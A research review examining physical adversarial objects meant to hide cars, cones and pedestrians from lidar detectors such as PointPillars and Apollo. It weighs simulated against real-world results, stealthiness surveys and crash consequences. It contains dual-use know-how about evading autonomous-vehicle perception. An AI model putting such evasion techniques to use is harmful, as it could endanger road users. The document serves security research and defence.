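An attacker with a copy of the detector still has to build the shape, mount it and have a real lidar scan it. That scan will differ from the simulated one because the beams hit different points, the material returns more or less light than the simulation assumed, the object sits a few centimetres or degrees from its simulated position, and the sensor may be a different model. Researchers have studied some of these effects separately, mostly by making the simulation more realistic, and have tested very few built objects.

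### Where the beams land

The rows of the HDL-64E are about 0.4 degrees apart, which is 10 cm at a distance of 15 m and 21 cm at 30 m. Suppose an optimized shape has a notch 8 cm tall that affects detection. A row falls inside the notch about three times in four at 15 m, but less than two times in five at 30 m.

Small movements change which parts of the surface the rows hit. If the sensor is 1.73 m above the road, as on the KITTI car, a row that hits an object at a height of 1 m from 15 m away hits it 5 cm lower from 16 m away. That is almost half the gap between rows, so after one metre of driving the detector receives a noticeably different sample of the same surface.

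The spacing between scan rows also limits how much detail one scan can record. Rows 10 cm apart can capture relief that repeats every 21 cm or more, and finer relief appears as a false, coarser pattern. On the usual starting mesh of 162 vertices, neighbouring vertices are roughly 15 to 20 cm apart. One or two rows pass between neighbours at 15 m, and often none does at 30 m.

A simulator with the right beam angles reproduces the effects of sparse beams, so sparsity alone doesn't make real scans differ from simulated ones. It becomes a problem when a shape is optimized against only a few beam patterns. Tu and colleagues optimized each rooftop shape over thousands of cars at many distances, so a shape that relied on one pattern would have had a poor average loss. Optimizing a shape at a single distance doesn't penalize that reliance.

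The simulated beams also leave out measurement errors that real ones have. A real pulse spreads into a spot a few centimetres wide. At the object's edge, part of the spot hits the object and the rest lands behind it, and the sensor may report either distance or one in between. Range errors of a couple of centimetres are also normal. Taking the beam directions from a recorded scan, as Cao and colleagues did, keeps the errors in direction but not those in distance.

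### Testing the sparsity explanation

The AE-Morpher study is the most direct attempt to show that sparse beams make built objects less effective at evading detection. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues argue that an optimized shape's effect on the detector depends on the positions of scattered vertices, but most beams hit the faces between them. On a spiky surface, a beam that lands slightly to one side of a vertex measures a very different distance. AE-Morpher keeps the vertices that matter most to the detector and replaces the surface around them with flat patches, so that a beam landing nearby measures nearly the same distance.

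The researchers first checked the premise with a desktop test. They scanned a plastic figurine, moved the lidar and scanned it again, then did the same with a box. The figurine's points changed a lot, while the box's hardly changed. This confirms the geometric effect, but the test didn't include a detector, so it doesn't show that the change is large enough to affect detection.

The main test used SVL, an open-source driving simulator with its own 64-line lidar, and 200 shapes per detector, all of which had hidden the car digitally at 15 m. The table shows the percentage that still hid the car in SVL, before and after reconstruction.

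| Detector | Shape | 10 m | 14 m | 15 m | 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | original | 46.5 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 34.5 |
| PointPillars | reconstructed | 51.5 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 41.0 |
| PointRCNN | original | 38.5 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 44.5 |
| PointRCNN | reconstructed | 41.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 50.5 |

Before anything was built, moving to a more detailed simulation was enough to make more than half of the original PointPillars shapes fail at the distance they were made for. Reconstruction recovered most of the loss at 15 m, which fits the idea that the originals depended on exactly where the beams landed.

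The result at 16 m is harder to explain. One metre farther back, the rate for reconstructed PointPillars shapes fell from 84% to 41%, while the rate for the originals fell by only 11.5 points. If flat patches made a shape insensitive to small shifts of the beams, the reconstructed shapes should have lost less than the originals. Their advantage was 6.5 points at 16 m and 5 points at 10 m, and with 200 shapes both differences could be due to chance. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m between scans, so it could cross the stretch of road where the 84% rate applies without scanning the object once.

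Part of the drop may be unrelated to the shapes. The originals also did worse at 16 m, on both detectors. All 200 shapes were tested on a car in the same simulated scene, so if moving back a metre happened to put a row of points on a more recognizable part of the car, it would have helped the detector against every shape. Repeating the test with several cars and at intervals of 10 or 20 cm would show whether the peak at 15 m is real or specific to this scene.

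### Where the reconstruction helps

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues also tested five of the shapes by driving the simulated lidar towards the car, using Apollo 7.0 with PointPillars as its lidar detector. As the lidar moved from 20 m to 2 m away, Apollo missed the car in an average of 71% of frames with the originals and 86% with the reconstructions. On the drive from 10 m to 2 m, the averages were 59% and 98%.

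Subtracting the short drive from the long one gives roughly 80% for the originals and 77% for the reconstructions between 20 m and 10 m, assuming that the last 8 m went the same way in both drives. The whole gain therefore came from within 10 m, where the beams are closest together. The sparsity explanation would predict a larger gain farther away, and the stationary test found the largest gain at 15 m and almost none at 10 m.

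Other results support the explanation. Making the flat patches taller raised the success rate, as expected if more rows then land on them, though it also made the object bigger. In another simulated test, the approaching car had two lidars in different positions, each with its own copy of PointPillars, and the attack failed if either copy detected the target car. This lowered the success rate by at most 10.4%. Two lidars sample a surface differently, so the rate would have dropped much more if the shape worked only for one exact pattern of points.

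However, comparing originals with reconstructions isn't a clean test of surface relief. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues say they basically followed the method of Tu and colleagues, but their originals covered 2.5 to 3.3 m² seen from behind. The size limits in the earlier rooftop study allow at most 1.4 m², and the whole back of a car 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m tall covers 2.4 m². A printability check also found that their original wasn't watertight, and moving the vertices of a closed sphere can't open a hole in it. So we probably can't infer much from the 46% about how the earlier rooftop meshes would have fared.

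Reconstruction also shrinks the object by about two-thirds and involves testing the detector at several distances to decide what to keep. Either change could affect the success rate even if flat faces had no effect. An experiment that varied only surface roughness, with size and selection fixed, would isolate its effect.

The reconstructed shapes still evade detection mainly because of the uneven lines their flat patches leave in the scan. When Zhu, Zhao and colleagues smoothed the point clouds before passing them to PointPillars, the share of shapes that evaded detection fell from 84% to 22.5%. Smoothing also lowered the detector's average precision on ordinary KITTI objects, from 86.6 to 80.8 for cars and from 81.9 to 62.9 for cyclists, which limits its use as a defence.

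### Light that does not come back

A lidar records a point only if enough light returns. For a matt surface larger than the laser spot, the returning light is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the beam and the surface normal, and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. A face tilted by 80 degrees returns 17% of the light that it would if it faced the sensor. At 15 m, it returns as little light as a face of the same material that faces the sensor at 36 m. If the material is also dark, the point may be missing from the scan. This affects optimized shapes more than ordinary ones, because simulated points on steep faces also move the most when a vertex moves.

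The simulated lidar in *FormulaZero* (2020), a study of autonomous racing, also ignores materials, whereas real surfaces such as glass return nothing and leave holes in the scan. The paper proposes deleting random beams from the simulated data during training. An attack study could do the same while optimizing a shape, although random deletion wouldn't reproduce the tendency of steep faces to vanish first.

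Most detectors also use the intensity of the light returned from each point. Cheng and colleagues set intensity to zero to isolate the effect of geometry, and because different lidar models report very different values, so detectors trained on different datasets may learn conflicting patterns. But a scan of a built object will include intensity values, and setting them to zero leaves out their effect on the detector.

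Simulations that model only geometry leave out the intensity of lidar points, which can affect detection on its own. *OBJVanish* tested this in simulation by changing the intensity of the points on a pedestrian without adding any object. Detection rates fell for all six detectors in all three scenes, by 6 to 22 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own summary that intensity leaves some detectors unaffected. A built object's material could therefore add to the effect of its shape or cancel some of it, and a geometry-only simulation can't show which. Nobody has run the equivalent test for cars with something on the roof.

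*Adv3D* (2023), which searches for vehicle shapes that cause trouble for a whole driving system, uses a more complete simulation. It rebuilds scenes from several recorded drives and stores the measured intensity of each point on the rebuilt surfaces. This works for roads and cars that a lidar has already scanned, but a newly optimized shape has no recorded intensity, so the simulation would have to use one from a similar material.

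### Position and heading

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues found that their road results fell short of their simulated ones, and they give placement as one reason. Simulated objects can float, so the optimizer could attach a shape anywhere on the car. On a real car, gravity and the available fixings ruled out some of the best positions.

In the drone study, a position error of 15 cm cut a rooftop mesh's success rate by nearly half. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of heading errors in their 2026 work on cars that share sensor data. Their objects only need to go undetected from directly behind, so they were optimized for a 5-degree cone. Looking from behind, PointPillars missed a car-shaped mesh with an altered rear in 91% of simulated frames, and in 78% when the heading was randomly off by up to 10 degrees. For a hollow structure that lets beams through from behind, the same errors reduced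 the miss rate from 61% to 40%, because turning the structure exposes its sides. PointPillars missed a plain car in 9% of frames.

Both results come from shapes optimized over a narrow range of poses. Sampling a wider range reduces the sensitivity, as the Apollo studies found for position, but doesn't remove it. In AE-Morpher's simulated approaches from 10 m away, the object went undetected in an average of 85% of frames from the neighbouring lane, where the viewing angle was 19 degrees, compared with 98% from straight behind.

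### Surroundings

A road also contains other cars, people, walls and vegetation, which add points to a scan. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues think this weakened their attack, and compare about 450,000 points in the real environment with about 7,000 in the simulated one. The 450,000 points can't come from a single scan, because a 16-line sensor taking 2,000 readings per line and turn records at most 32,000 points per turn, so it would need about 14 turns. The real scans were probably still fuller than the simulated ones, but by much less than a factor of 64.

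Liu and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they tested the same kinds of object in a simulated dataset, OPV2V, and in recorded scans from V2X-Real. They simulated the object's own points in both cases, so only the surrounding scene and the sensor changed. PointPillars missed a plain car in 9% of simulated frames and 33% of recorded ones, and the optimized car-shaped mesh in 91% and 78%. If it also missed the mesh in every frame where it missed the plain car, the optimized mesh removed 90% of the remaining detections in simulation and 67% in the recorded scans. For a small panel mounted behind an ordinary car, the figures were 20% and 3%.

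The raw miss rate of 78% still looks high, so without the plain car for comparison, the simulated result would seem to hold for the built object even though much of the effect was lost.

*AdaSplats* (2022), a paper on building realistic lidar simulations from recorded point clouds, notes that data from hand-made virtual worlds such as CARLA differ enough from real scans to limit how well networks trained on them work on the road. Adversarial studies often do the reverse and feed simulated scans to a network trained on KITTI's real scans, as Cheng and colleagues did in their CARLA tests.

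### Sixteen lines on a real road

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues scanned two reconstructed shapes outdoors with an RS-LiDAR-16, a 16-line sensor, and ran PointPillars on the scans. In the first test, at night, they put one shape on the roof of a parked car and moved the lidar slowly towards the car from 12 m away. The detector missed the car in 71.4% of the frames, and in none when plain cardboard was on the roof instead. The shape was also made of cardboard, so a difference in material can't explain the result, which is an advantage over the tests with printed cubes in the Apollo studies.

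Such a sensor puts very few lines on the object. Guesmi and Shafique list the VLP-16, a comparable model, with 16 lines over 30 degrees, so neighbouring lines are 2 degrees apart. That spacing is 42 cm at 12 m and 10 cm at 3 m. An object half a metre tall would get one or two lines at 12 m, where the approach starts, and four or five at 3 m. The simulator's 64-line sensor would put about six lines on it at 12 m. At that distance, the real sensor would put three or four lines on the car, which is 1.5 m tall.

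At the start of the drive, only one or two scan lines hit the object, so almost none of its vertical relief can have reached the detector. PointPillars probably missed the car there because of something coarse, such as how high the points were or how they varied along a single line. The control is evidence against the mere presence of cargo as the cause. However, the control may not match the shaped object in height, and with lines 42 cm apart, a different number of them could hit a slightly taller or shorter board.

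The second test took place in daylight with another model of car. The object was on the boot lid, and the lidar approached from directly behind, from 12 m away to 3 m. PointPillars missed the car in 80.8% of frames. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rate was higher than in the first test because the flat patches were taller. The car, the position and the lighting also changed, so the two tests can't isolate the effect of patch height. They report no plain-board result for this car, and blocking part of a car's back with a plain object could also affect detection.

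Neither road test has a reported frame count, so a rate of 71.4% could mean 5 misses in 7 frames or 250 in 350. More importantly, neither test included an unreconstructed shape. The evidence that flat faces narrow the gap therefore comes entirely from the simulator, and the road tests show only that one design in each setting often worked.

The size of the remaining gap is also uncertain. The simulated approaches from 10 m and 15 m had average rates of 98% and 88%, compared with 71% and 81% on the road from 12 m, but the shapes, cars, mounting positions and sensors all differed. It isn't clear whether a coarser sensor raises or lowers the success rate, since it records less of both the shape and the car. In the field results of *OBJVanish*, where people carried ordinary props with no fine relief for a coarser sensor to miss, the average success rate over six detectors rose from 87% with a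 128-line sensor to 94% with a 32-line one.

### Printed objects in 2025 and 2026

Cheng and colleagues printed one of their simulated shapes and put it on a small car in front of a second car with a lidar. They show a photograph and the resulting point cloud beside the matching scene in CARLA, and conclude that simulation can be an effective proxy for physical tests. They describe the demonstration as small in scale, and they don't report a success rate, the number of scans, a control or the sensor used. They leave physical tests out of their formal protocol because of the cost and the lack of standard set-ups. One scene that looks right is a reason to test further, but it doesn't yet support their conclusion about simulation in general.

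Liu and colleagues went further by building full-size objects, but not the optimized ones, which they say would need industrial manufacturing. They made the hollow structure and the panel by hand in their unoptimized starting forms. On a closed road with everything stationary, PointPillars missed the target from behind and found it from the side. This is good evidence that beams pass through gaps and stop at panels as expected, but it doesn't test the optimization. They printed the optimized versions only at 1:35 scale and scanned them without reporting a detector's output. At that scale, a 1 cm range error corresponds to 35 cm on a full-size car.

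The table lists these trials with the printed objects from the Apollo studies and the carried props of *OBJVanish*. Three trials have a full-size shaped object, a plain control and a success rate, but only the two on Apollo also have frame counts. Those two used versions of Apollo's network that were out of date by 2021.

| Trial | Sensor | Detector | Control | Frames | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
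| Printed object on the road, Cao and colleagues, 2019 | HDL-64E, 64 lines | Apollo 2.0 | plain box, missed in 6 of 18 frames | 36 | missed in all 36 |
| Printed 75 cm cube, Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021 | HDL-64E, 64 lines | Apollo 2.5 | plain cube, missed in 15 of 99 frames | 108 | missed in 107 |
| Miniature cone, Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021 | VLP-16, 16 lines, and a phone camera | Apollo 5.5, lidar and camera | plain cone, missed at 1 of 20 positions | 20 positions | missed at 18 |
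| Shape on a car roof, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | RS-LiDAR-16, 16 lines | PointPillars | plain cardboard, car always found | not stated | car missed in 71.4% |
| Shape on a boot lid, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | RS-LiDAR-16, 16 lines | PointPillars | none reported | not stated | car missed in 80.8% |
| Printed object on a small car, Cheng and colleagues, 2025 | not named | not named | none reported | not stated | demonstration, no rate |
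| Props carried by a pedestrian, *OBJVanish*, 2025 | RS-Ruby, 128 lines | six detectors, fine-tuned on real scans | none reported | not stated | 82% to 91% success, depending on the detector |
| Full-size unoptimized prototypes, Liu and colleagues, 2026 | VLP-32C, 32 lines | PointPillars | side view, vehicle found | not stated | missed from behind, no rate |
| Optimized prints at 1:35, Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Unitree L2 | none | unoptimized prints | not stated | scans only |

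## Shapes that pass for ordinary objects

An object that fools a detector is of little use to an attacker if people find it odd enough to remove or report. Whether an object is inconspicuous depends on its setting as well as its shape, since a canoe looks normal on a car roof but alarming in the middle of a lane. Attacks on camera networks also need to be inconspicuous, and *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses posters that look like the road surface.

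Most lidar studies measure inconspicuousness indirectly, by how far the shape has moved from an ordinary one, how smooth or large it is, or whether a classifier still recognizes it. Only a few researchers have asked people whether the shapes look ordinary.

### Furniture on the roof

Tu and colleagues took models of six everyday objects from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, and put them on the roofs of cars in the KITTI dataset. For each object, the optimizer could move every vertex by up to 3 cm, slide the whole object by up to 10 cm and turn it to any heading. The researchers then checked whether a classifier trained on ShapeNet still recognized the altered objects.

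The table gives the percentage of cars that PIXOR detected without the object but missed with it. The fifth column shows results for the same attack on a copy of PIXOR that Tu and colleagues had retrained with random meshes on car roofs. The last column gives the classifier's percentage for the correct class before and after optimization.

| Object | Size (m) | Ordinary object | Optimized object | Optimized object, retrained PIXOR | Classifier |
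|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 1.69 × 0.85 × 0.94 | 23.3 | 68.6 | 12.4 | 93.1 / 93.8 |
| Canoe | 3.51 × 0.81 × 0.68 | 26.9 | 59.5 | 19.6 | 99.6 / 99.9 |
| Table | 1.57 × 0.83 × 0.86 | 18.9 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 99.8 / 99.7 |
| Cabinet | 1.29 × 0.91 × 0.76 | 20.7 | 54.1 | 7.3 | 93.4 / 94.2 |
| Chair | 1.42 × 0.64 × 0.71 | 14.1 | 23.3 | 6.6 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| Bike | 1.70 × 0.76 × 1.08 | 19.6 | 32.4 | 14.0 | 94.4 / 92.3 |

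On average, optimization raised the rate from 21% to 48%. Dents of 3 cm can affect PIXOR's detections because a point that moves 3 cm along one axis has about a 30% chance of crossing into another of PIXOR's 10 cm voxels. The rate rose least for the chair and the bike, probably because their thin parts return fewer points for the optimizer to work with.

The dents may not explain the whole gain, however, because the optimizer could also turn and slide the objects. A canoe turned sideways on a car 1.6 m wide would stick out by nearly a metre on each side. It would not look like normal cargo, even though no vertex would have moved more than 3 cm relative to the canoe and the classifier would still classify it as a canoe. Testing the ordinary objects at the headings and positions the optimizer chose would separate the effect of the dents from that of the placement. It would also help predict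 how much of the gain would remain in a real scan, since a lidar's range errors of a couple of centimetres are nearly as large as the dents.

Ordinary objects matter at least as much for safety as optimized shapes, because they made PIXOR fail on about one car in five with no attacker involved. Some of these failures are probably misplaced boxes rather than missed cars, since the test uses an IoU threshold of 0.7. But people carry such cargo every day. If one car in 200 had something like this on its roof, PIXOR would fail on about one car in 1,000 because of it, on any road, whereas an optimized shape does harm only where someone has put it.

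Retraining helped a lot. All six optimized objects hid fewer cars from the retrained PIXOR than the ordinary ones had hidden from the original. The random meshes used in retraining didn't resemble furniture, so the network must have learned something general about cars with objects on top. Tu and colleagues give no figures for the ordinary objects against the retrained network, but they would probably hide even fewer cars.

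The detector's average precision on unaltered KITTI scans barely changed, from 74.4 to 74.9, so the benchmark revealed neither the weakness nor the improvement. *ECCV 2026 Paper Acceptance* (2026), a notice from IZMD, a research centre at the University of Wuppertal, describes robustness tests of four lidar detectors, whose results similarly suggest that a better benchmark score doesn't mean a car is safer.

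### What the measures miss

The distance from a starting shape is the easiest measure to include in an optimization, but it predicts visible change poorly. Cao, Wang and colleagues also compared pictures of the plain and optimized objects using LPIPS, a neural-network score of how different two images look. For the toy car, LPIPS was 0.02 in one test and 0.17 in another, although the vertices had moved an average of 3.5 cm in the first and 3.3 cm in the second.

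An average distance also hides spikes. The randomly dented cones had almost the same average movement as the optimized ones, but their largest movement was 10.3 cm, compared with 2 cm for the optimized shape.

LPIPS has a different problem, because it compares a picture of the altered object with one of the original, which a passing driver never sees. A worn cone can look clearly different from a new one and still look ordinary. A more useful measure would compare the object with the range of cones found on real roads. Unchanged scenery also fills most of each picture, which probably lowers the score.

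Smoothness is an even weaker indicator of whether an object looks ordinary. The optimized cones were about as smooth as a plain one, but a rounded lump that doesn't resemble any familiar object could be just as smooth.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues measure how inconspicuous an object is by its size. Its "stealthiness" is 100% minus its area as a percentage of the car's, both seen from behind. Larger objects fooled the detector more often, so an attacker has to give up some stealthiness to hide the car more reliably. Their highest-scoring object had 16.7% of the car's area, for a stealthiness of 83.3%, and hid the car in 80.7% of the frames on a simulated approach from 20 m.

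The 83.3% is the share of the car's rear view that the object leaves uncovered, not the share of people who would overlook it. On a car 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, it corresponds to about 0.4 m² of cardboard. The canoe above would cover up to 23% of the same rear view and score as low as 77%, although most drivers would find a canoe less strange than shaped cardboard.

### Asking people

Cao, Wang and colleagues recruited 105 people with driving experience on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and showed them pictures of red traffic cones. One cone was plain, one was optimized, and two were ordinary cones with broken shapes. The researchers rendered each cone into two KITTI photographs, both near the camera and far from it. The participants judged whether each object was a valid traffic cone, and chose the one with the most anomalous shape or answered that none was.

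About 60% of participants accepted the optimized cone as valid, roughly the same share as for the plain cone and a larger share than for the broken ones. They also chose the optimized cone as the most anomalous less often than any other cone, including the plain one. Apollo detected both broken cones but missed the optimized one, so the damage that people notice isn't what makes the detector fail.

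However, about 40% rejected the plain cone too. Cao, Wang and colleagues suggest this was because its colour and shading didn't match the photographs. If so, the answers depend partly on the quality of the rendering, which could hide a real difference between the shapes. With 105 participants, a figure of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the study could also miss a modest difference. It supports the claim that the dents don't stand out in a picture, but it doesn't test whether people would leave a lone cone standing in a traffic lane, which may look out of place whatever its shape.

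Zhu, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 25 people, using pictures like those of the cardboard shape on the boot lid in their daytime road test. Ten found the cardboard unusual or abrupt, 18 took it for a decoration the owner had chosen, and 21 didn't think it could cause a crash. Eight felt they would need to tell the driver about it. Many of those who found it abrupt objected to the bare cardboard and thought paint would help.

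With only 25 respondents, the results are imprecise. If ten of them found the object abrupt, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Eighteen of the 25 had at least some familiarity with adversarial objects, so they weren't typical road users. The questionnaire had no picture of a plain board or ordinary luggage for comparison, and asking whether the object is a "personalized decoration" suggests an innocent explanation that people might not think of on their own.

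Zhu, Zhao and colleagues treat the eight people who would tell the driver as a small number, but many people see a car in traffic. If each had the same 32% chance of wanting to warn the driver, there would be a 90% chance that at least one of the first six would want to. A warning would matter only if the driver didn't know about the object, and people who want to warn the driver may not do so.

### Pedestrians carrying things

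*OBJVanish* limits its search to seven verbs, 13 objects and eight positions, which gives 728 combinations. The objects include an umbrella, a box, a guitar case, a folding chair, a teddy bear and a wheelchair. A typical description is of a person standing and holding an umbrella above their head.

A text encoder converts each sentence into numbers, which the text-to-3D generator LGM uses to build a figure from many small, soft-edged blobs. A simulated lidar then scans the figure.

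The researchers can't use gradients to adjust words directly, because nothing lies halfway between "hold" and "carry". Instead, they blend the encoded versions of all 728 sentences. Each sentence's weight is the product of three learned numbers, one each for its verb, object and position. The gradient adjusts these numbers over 300 steps, while a function called Gumbel-softmax pushes the blend towards a single sentence.

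The loss is the highest confidence among the boxes whose IoU with the person is above 0.5, and it can't fall below 0.1. The success test is stricter, because any box with an IoU of 0.1 or more counts as a detection. The loss can therefore reach its minimum while a box with an IoU of 0.3, for example, still prevents a success.

The list is also short enough to test in full. This would take 728 runs of the generator and the detector, one for each combination, while a single optimization already takes 300 steps. The full test would show where the optimized choice ranks and how many ordinary combinations do nearly as well.

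Before building the optimizer, the researchers ran a preliminary study in the CARLA simulator with pedestrians carrying various objects. The table shows, in percent, the detection rates from that study, averaged over its three scenes, and the attack success rates from the later field test.

| Detector | Plain pedestrian detected, simulation | Pedestrian with objects detected, simulation | Attack success, field test |
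|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 90.7 | 34.9 | 84.6 |
| IA-SSD | 83.8 | 31.0 | 90.3 |
| SAFDNet | 94.2 | 30.0 | 86.7 |
| VoxelNeXt | 84.6 | 21.5 | 90.6 |
| HEDNet | 86.9 | 22.2 | 85.3 |
| PDV | 80.4 | 14.1 | 81.6 |

Carrying objects cut the average detection rate across the six detectors from 87% to 26%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *OBJVanish* describes such combinations as the dominant factor in whether a detector misses a person.

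A further experiment suggests that the objects work mainly by hiding the body. The researchers put plain, unoptimized cubes in front of parts of the body and measured how often the detectors missed the person. The average miss rate was 80.4% with the torso covered, 78.1% with the feet covered and 52.3% with only the head covered.

In the comparison of search methods, optimizing only the verb and the object reached 77.3%, and optimizing the position as well added 10 points. This fits the cube results, because position largely determines which part of the body the object hides. The cube in front of the torso came within about 7 points of the full optimization, though the two experiments may not have used the same scenes.

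Before the field test, the researchers fine-tuned the detectors on about 5,000 labelled real scans. They then parked a car with an RS-Ruby 128-beam lidar at a test site for self-driving cars. Five participants moved around outdoors. One of them carried the chosen objects, and the researchers tested ten poses as that person walked towards the car. The success rate averaged 87% over the six detectors. Cloudy weather or a faster pace changed each detector's rate by at most about 3 percentage points.

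When the person walked across the sensor's view instead of towards it, the average fell to 79%. This is likely because an object in front of the chest no longer blocks the beams once the person is side-on to the car. People crossing a road are mostly side-on to traffic, so the lower figure is probably more relevant.

The field test has no control. The researchers don't report how often the detectors missed the four participants who carried nothing, or a person carrying randomly chosen objects, so it is unclear how much of the 87% comes from the optimization.

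The researchers also did not ask anyone whether the scenes looked normal, although they claim better stealth than earlier attacks. Real objects do well on every indirect measure because their shapes are unaltered and a classifier would recognize them easily, but a person walking down the street holding a folding chair overhead would still attract attention.

### Adversarial or merely rare

The optimized couch counts as an adversarial shape only if its dents contribute to the gain, beyond the effect of how the optimizer turned it. In *OBJVanish*, optimization adds 17 points over random combinations, but the objects in those combinations vary in size and position. A stricter comparison would use a plain box that covers the same part of the body. The main finding is that detectors often miss people who are partly hidden behind ordinary objects.

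A person crossing the road behind a large box is in the same danger whether or not anyone optimized the box, but the distinction matters for fixing the problem. If a detector misses an object because similar scenes are rare in its training data, adding such scenes should help, as it did for PIXOR. If an object blocks most of the lidar points on a person's body, more training can only teach the detector to recognize a person from fewer points. Any failure that a new optimization still finds after both remedies is a weakness in the network itself, which ordinary driving data are unlikely to reveal.

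The difference also affects estimates of how often detectors miss people on real roads. The 71% for random combinations gives every item on the lists the same chance, but real pedestrians carry backpacks far more often than swimming rings, and a backpack worn on the back hides almost nothing of the wearer from a car in front. A realistic estimate would weight each combination by how often people carry that object that way and by the direction from which cars see them.

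## Whether a missed detection leads to a collision

A missed detection leads to a crash only if the car's other safeguards also fail. The detector must keep missing the object until it is too late to brake, so that the tracker has nothing to follow. The car's other sensors must miss it as well, no simpler check can detect that the lidar is receiving light from something solid in the lane, and the emergency brake must fail. The claim that these shapes can cause crashes also assumes that cars on public roads run software much like the software researchers have attacked. Much of the evidence comes from one simulated experiment.

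### A hundred simulated crashes

Cao, Wang and colleagues tested Apollo 5.0 in LGSVL, the simulator that AE-Morpher later used under the name SVL. Apollo drove a car at 30 km/h along a single-lane road with a traffic cone in the middle of the lane. With a plain cone, the car stopped in all 100 runs. With the adversarial cone, the car kept its speed and hit the cone in all 100 runs. The camera and lidar networks both missed the adversarial cone in every logged frame.

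These runs test more than the detector, because Apollo's planning and control software decided whether to brake. The researchers reused a cone from their earlier tests instead of optimizing one for the simulated road.

However, the runs repeat a single scene. The car's path varied slightly between them because of randomness in the simulator and delays in its messages, so the result shows that the crash is repeatable, but not how often it would happen on other roads. The simulated car had a camera and a lidar, and the paper describes no radar, emergency brake or other traffic in the runs. Apollo 5.0 uses the same networks as version 5.5, for which the cones were optimized, so the attacker knew the target networks exactly.

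### How long the miss has to last

Cao, Wang and colleagues give 7 m as the braking distance at 25 mph, which implies very hard braking. At the same rate, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 4 m, or about 8 m if the software and brakes take half a second to react. For the car to hit the cone, Apollo therefore had to keep failing to detect it until the car was roughly 8 m away. At ten scans a second, the lidar makes about 32 scans as the car moves from 35 m away, the farthest distance used in optimizing the cones, to 8 m away.

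In tests on KITTI scenes, the cones went undetected at an average of 96% of positions. If misses at different positions were independent, only about a quarter of approaches would have 32 misses in a row. Misses at neighbouring positions probably occur together, so the true share is likely higher. In the simulator it was 100%, and because neither network ever reported the cone, the runs don't test whether the tracker could have followed it through gaps between detections.

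It is harder for a shape on a car's roof or boot lid to cause a collision, because a following car has usually been tracking the car ahead for some time before it gets close. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues give 15 m as the braking distance at 50 km/h, but their longest simulated drive started at 20 m. At that speed, a lidar makes only three or four scans between those two distances. Nearly three-quarters of the recorded frames come from closer than 15 m, when the car could no longer stop in time for a stationary vehicle.

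Their reconstructed shapes did best in those late frames. Three of the five hid the car in every frame of the drive from 10 m onward. The paper's introduction claims 100% over 20 m, but its table gives 82% to 91% for that drive. A tracker that keeps a lost car in memory for one second would cover the last 14 m at 50 km/h, so a miss that begins at 10 m might have no effect. A shape would have to hide the car from much farther away to get past the tracker, and the drives don't show whether these shapes can.

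The risk of collision also depends on the detector. The shape that Tu and colleagues optimized against PointRCNN almost never hid the host vehicle at close range, so a car using PointRCNN would probably detect the vehicle as it approached. The density version of PIXOR missed nearby cars most often, which is more dangerous.

### Whether the camera catches what the lidar misses

Guesmi and Shafique explain that cars combine sensors on the assumption that at least one will usually be right. If an attack affects only the lidar, a rule for combining the sensors could in principle rely on the camera instead. Cao, Wang and colleagues argue that combining sensors offers no guarantee, because a single object can fool both, as their dented cone did.

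Two other designs behave differently from the rule-based systems tested. In a cascade, a camera network draws a box around each car it finds in the image, and a lidar network then examines only the part of the scan behind each box. In network fusion, one network learns from the camera and lidar data together.

In *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) attacked Frustum PointNet, a cascaded model, by placing one coloured object on the roofs of cars in KITTI. They say the attack reduced the model's ability to detect a car by nearly 73%. That figure is the relative drop in average precision for cars of moderate difficulty, from 83.6 to 22.7, not the share of cars hidden.

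*Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021), by the same group, counted lost detections and added a fusion network called EPNet and a plain grey sphere as a control. The table shows the percentage of detected cars that each detector lost, alongside the results of Tu, Li and colleagues for the fusion detector MMF on KITTI. The unoptimized object is a sphere in the first two rows and a random mesh in the third.

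| Detector | Design | Unoptimized object | Attack on lidar only | Attack on camera only | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum PointNet | cascade | 24.4 | 34.2 | 42.8 | 55.6 |
| EPNet | fusion network | 5.5 | 5.9 | 48.6 | 63.2 |
| MMF | fusion network | 5.7 | 8.0 | 26.1 | 32.8 |

Optimizing the object's shape against the lidar input added at most 2.3 points to the effect of an ordinary object on the two fusion networks. This is the best evidence that a camera protects against optimized shapes. Abdelfattah and colleagues note that EPNet resembles PointRCNN with image features added, and that an earlier attack hid 32.3% of cars from PointRCNN. The comparison is loose, because the earlier attack allowed a larger mesh. The protection also disappears when the attacker can choose the object's colour, and EPNet then missed more cars than the cascade did.

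The cascade is easier to disturb through the lidar. The optimized shape cut average precision for cars of moderate difficulty from 85.1 to 37.8, but the sphere alone cut it to 51.5, which is 71% of that drop. Abdelfattah and colleagues think the sphere has this effect because the lidar network trains on narrow slices of the scan that barely extend beyond the car, so its training data rarely includes anything on a roof.

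Most of these lidar errors probably wouldn't cause a crash. Frustum PointNet draws one 3D box for every image box, on the assumption that each contains a car. In the tests, recall stayed high at low IoU thresholds, which means the lidar attack mostly moved or resized boxes without removing them. A self-driving car would still have a reason to brake for a badly placed box. An attack on the camera is more serious, because if the image network proposes no box, the lidar network never examines that part of the scan.

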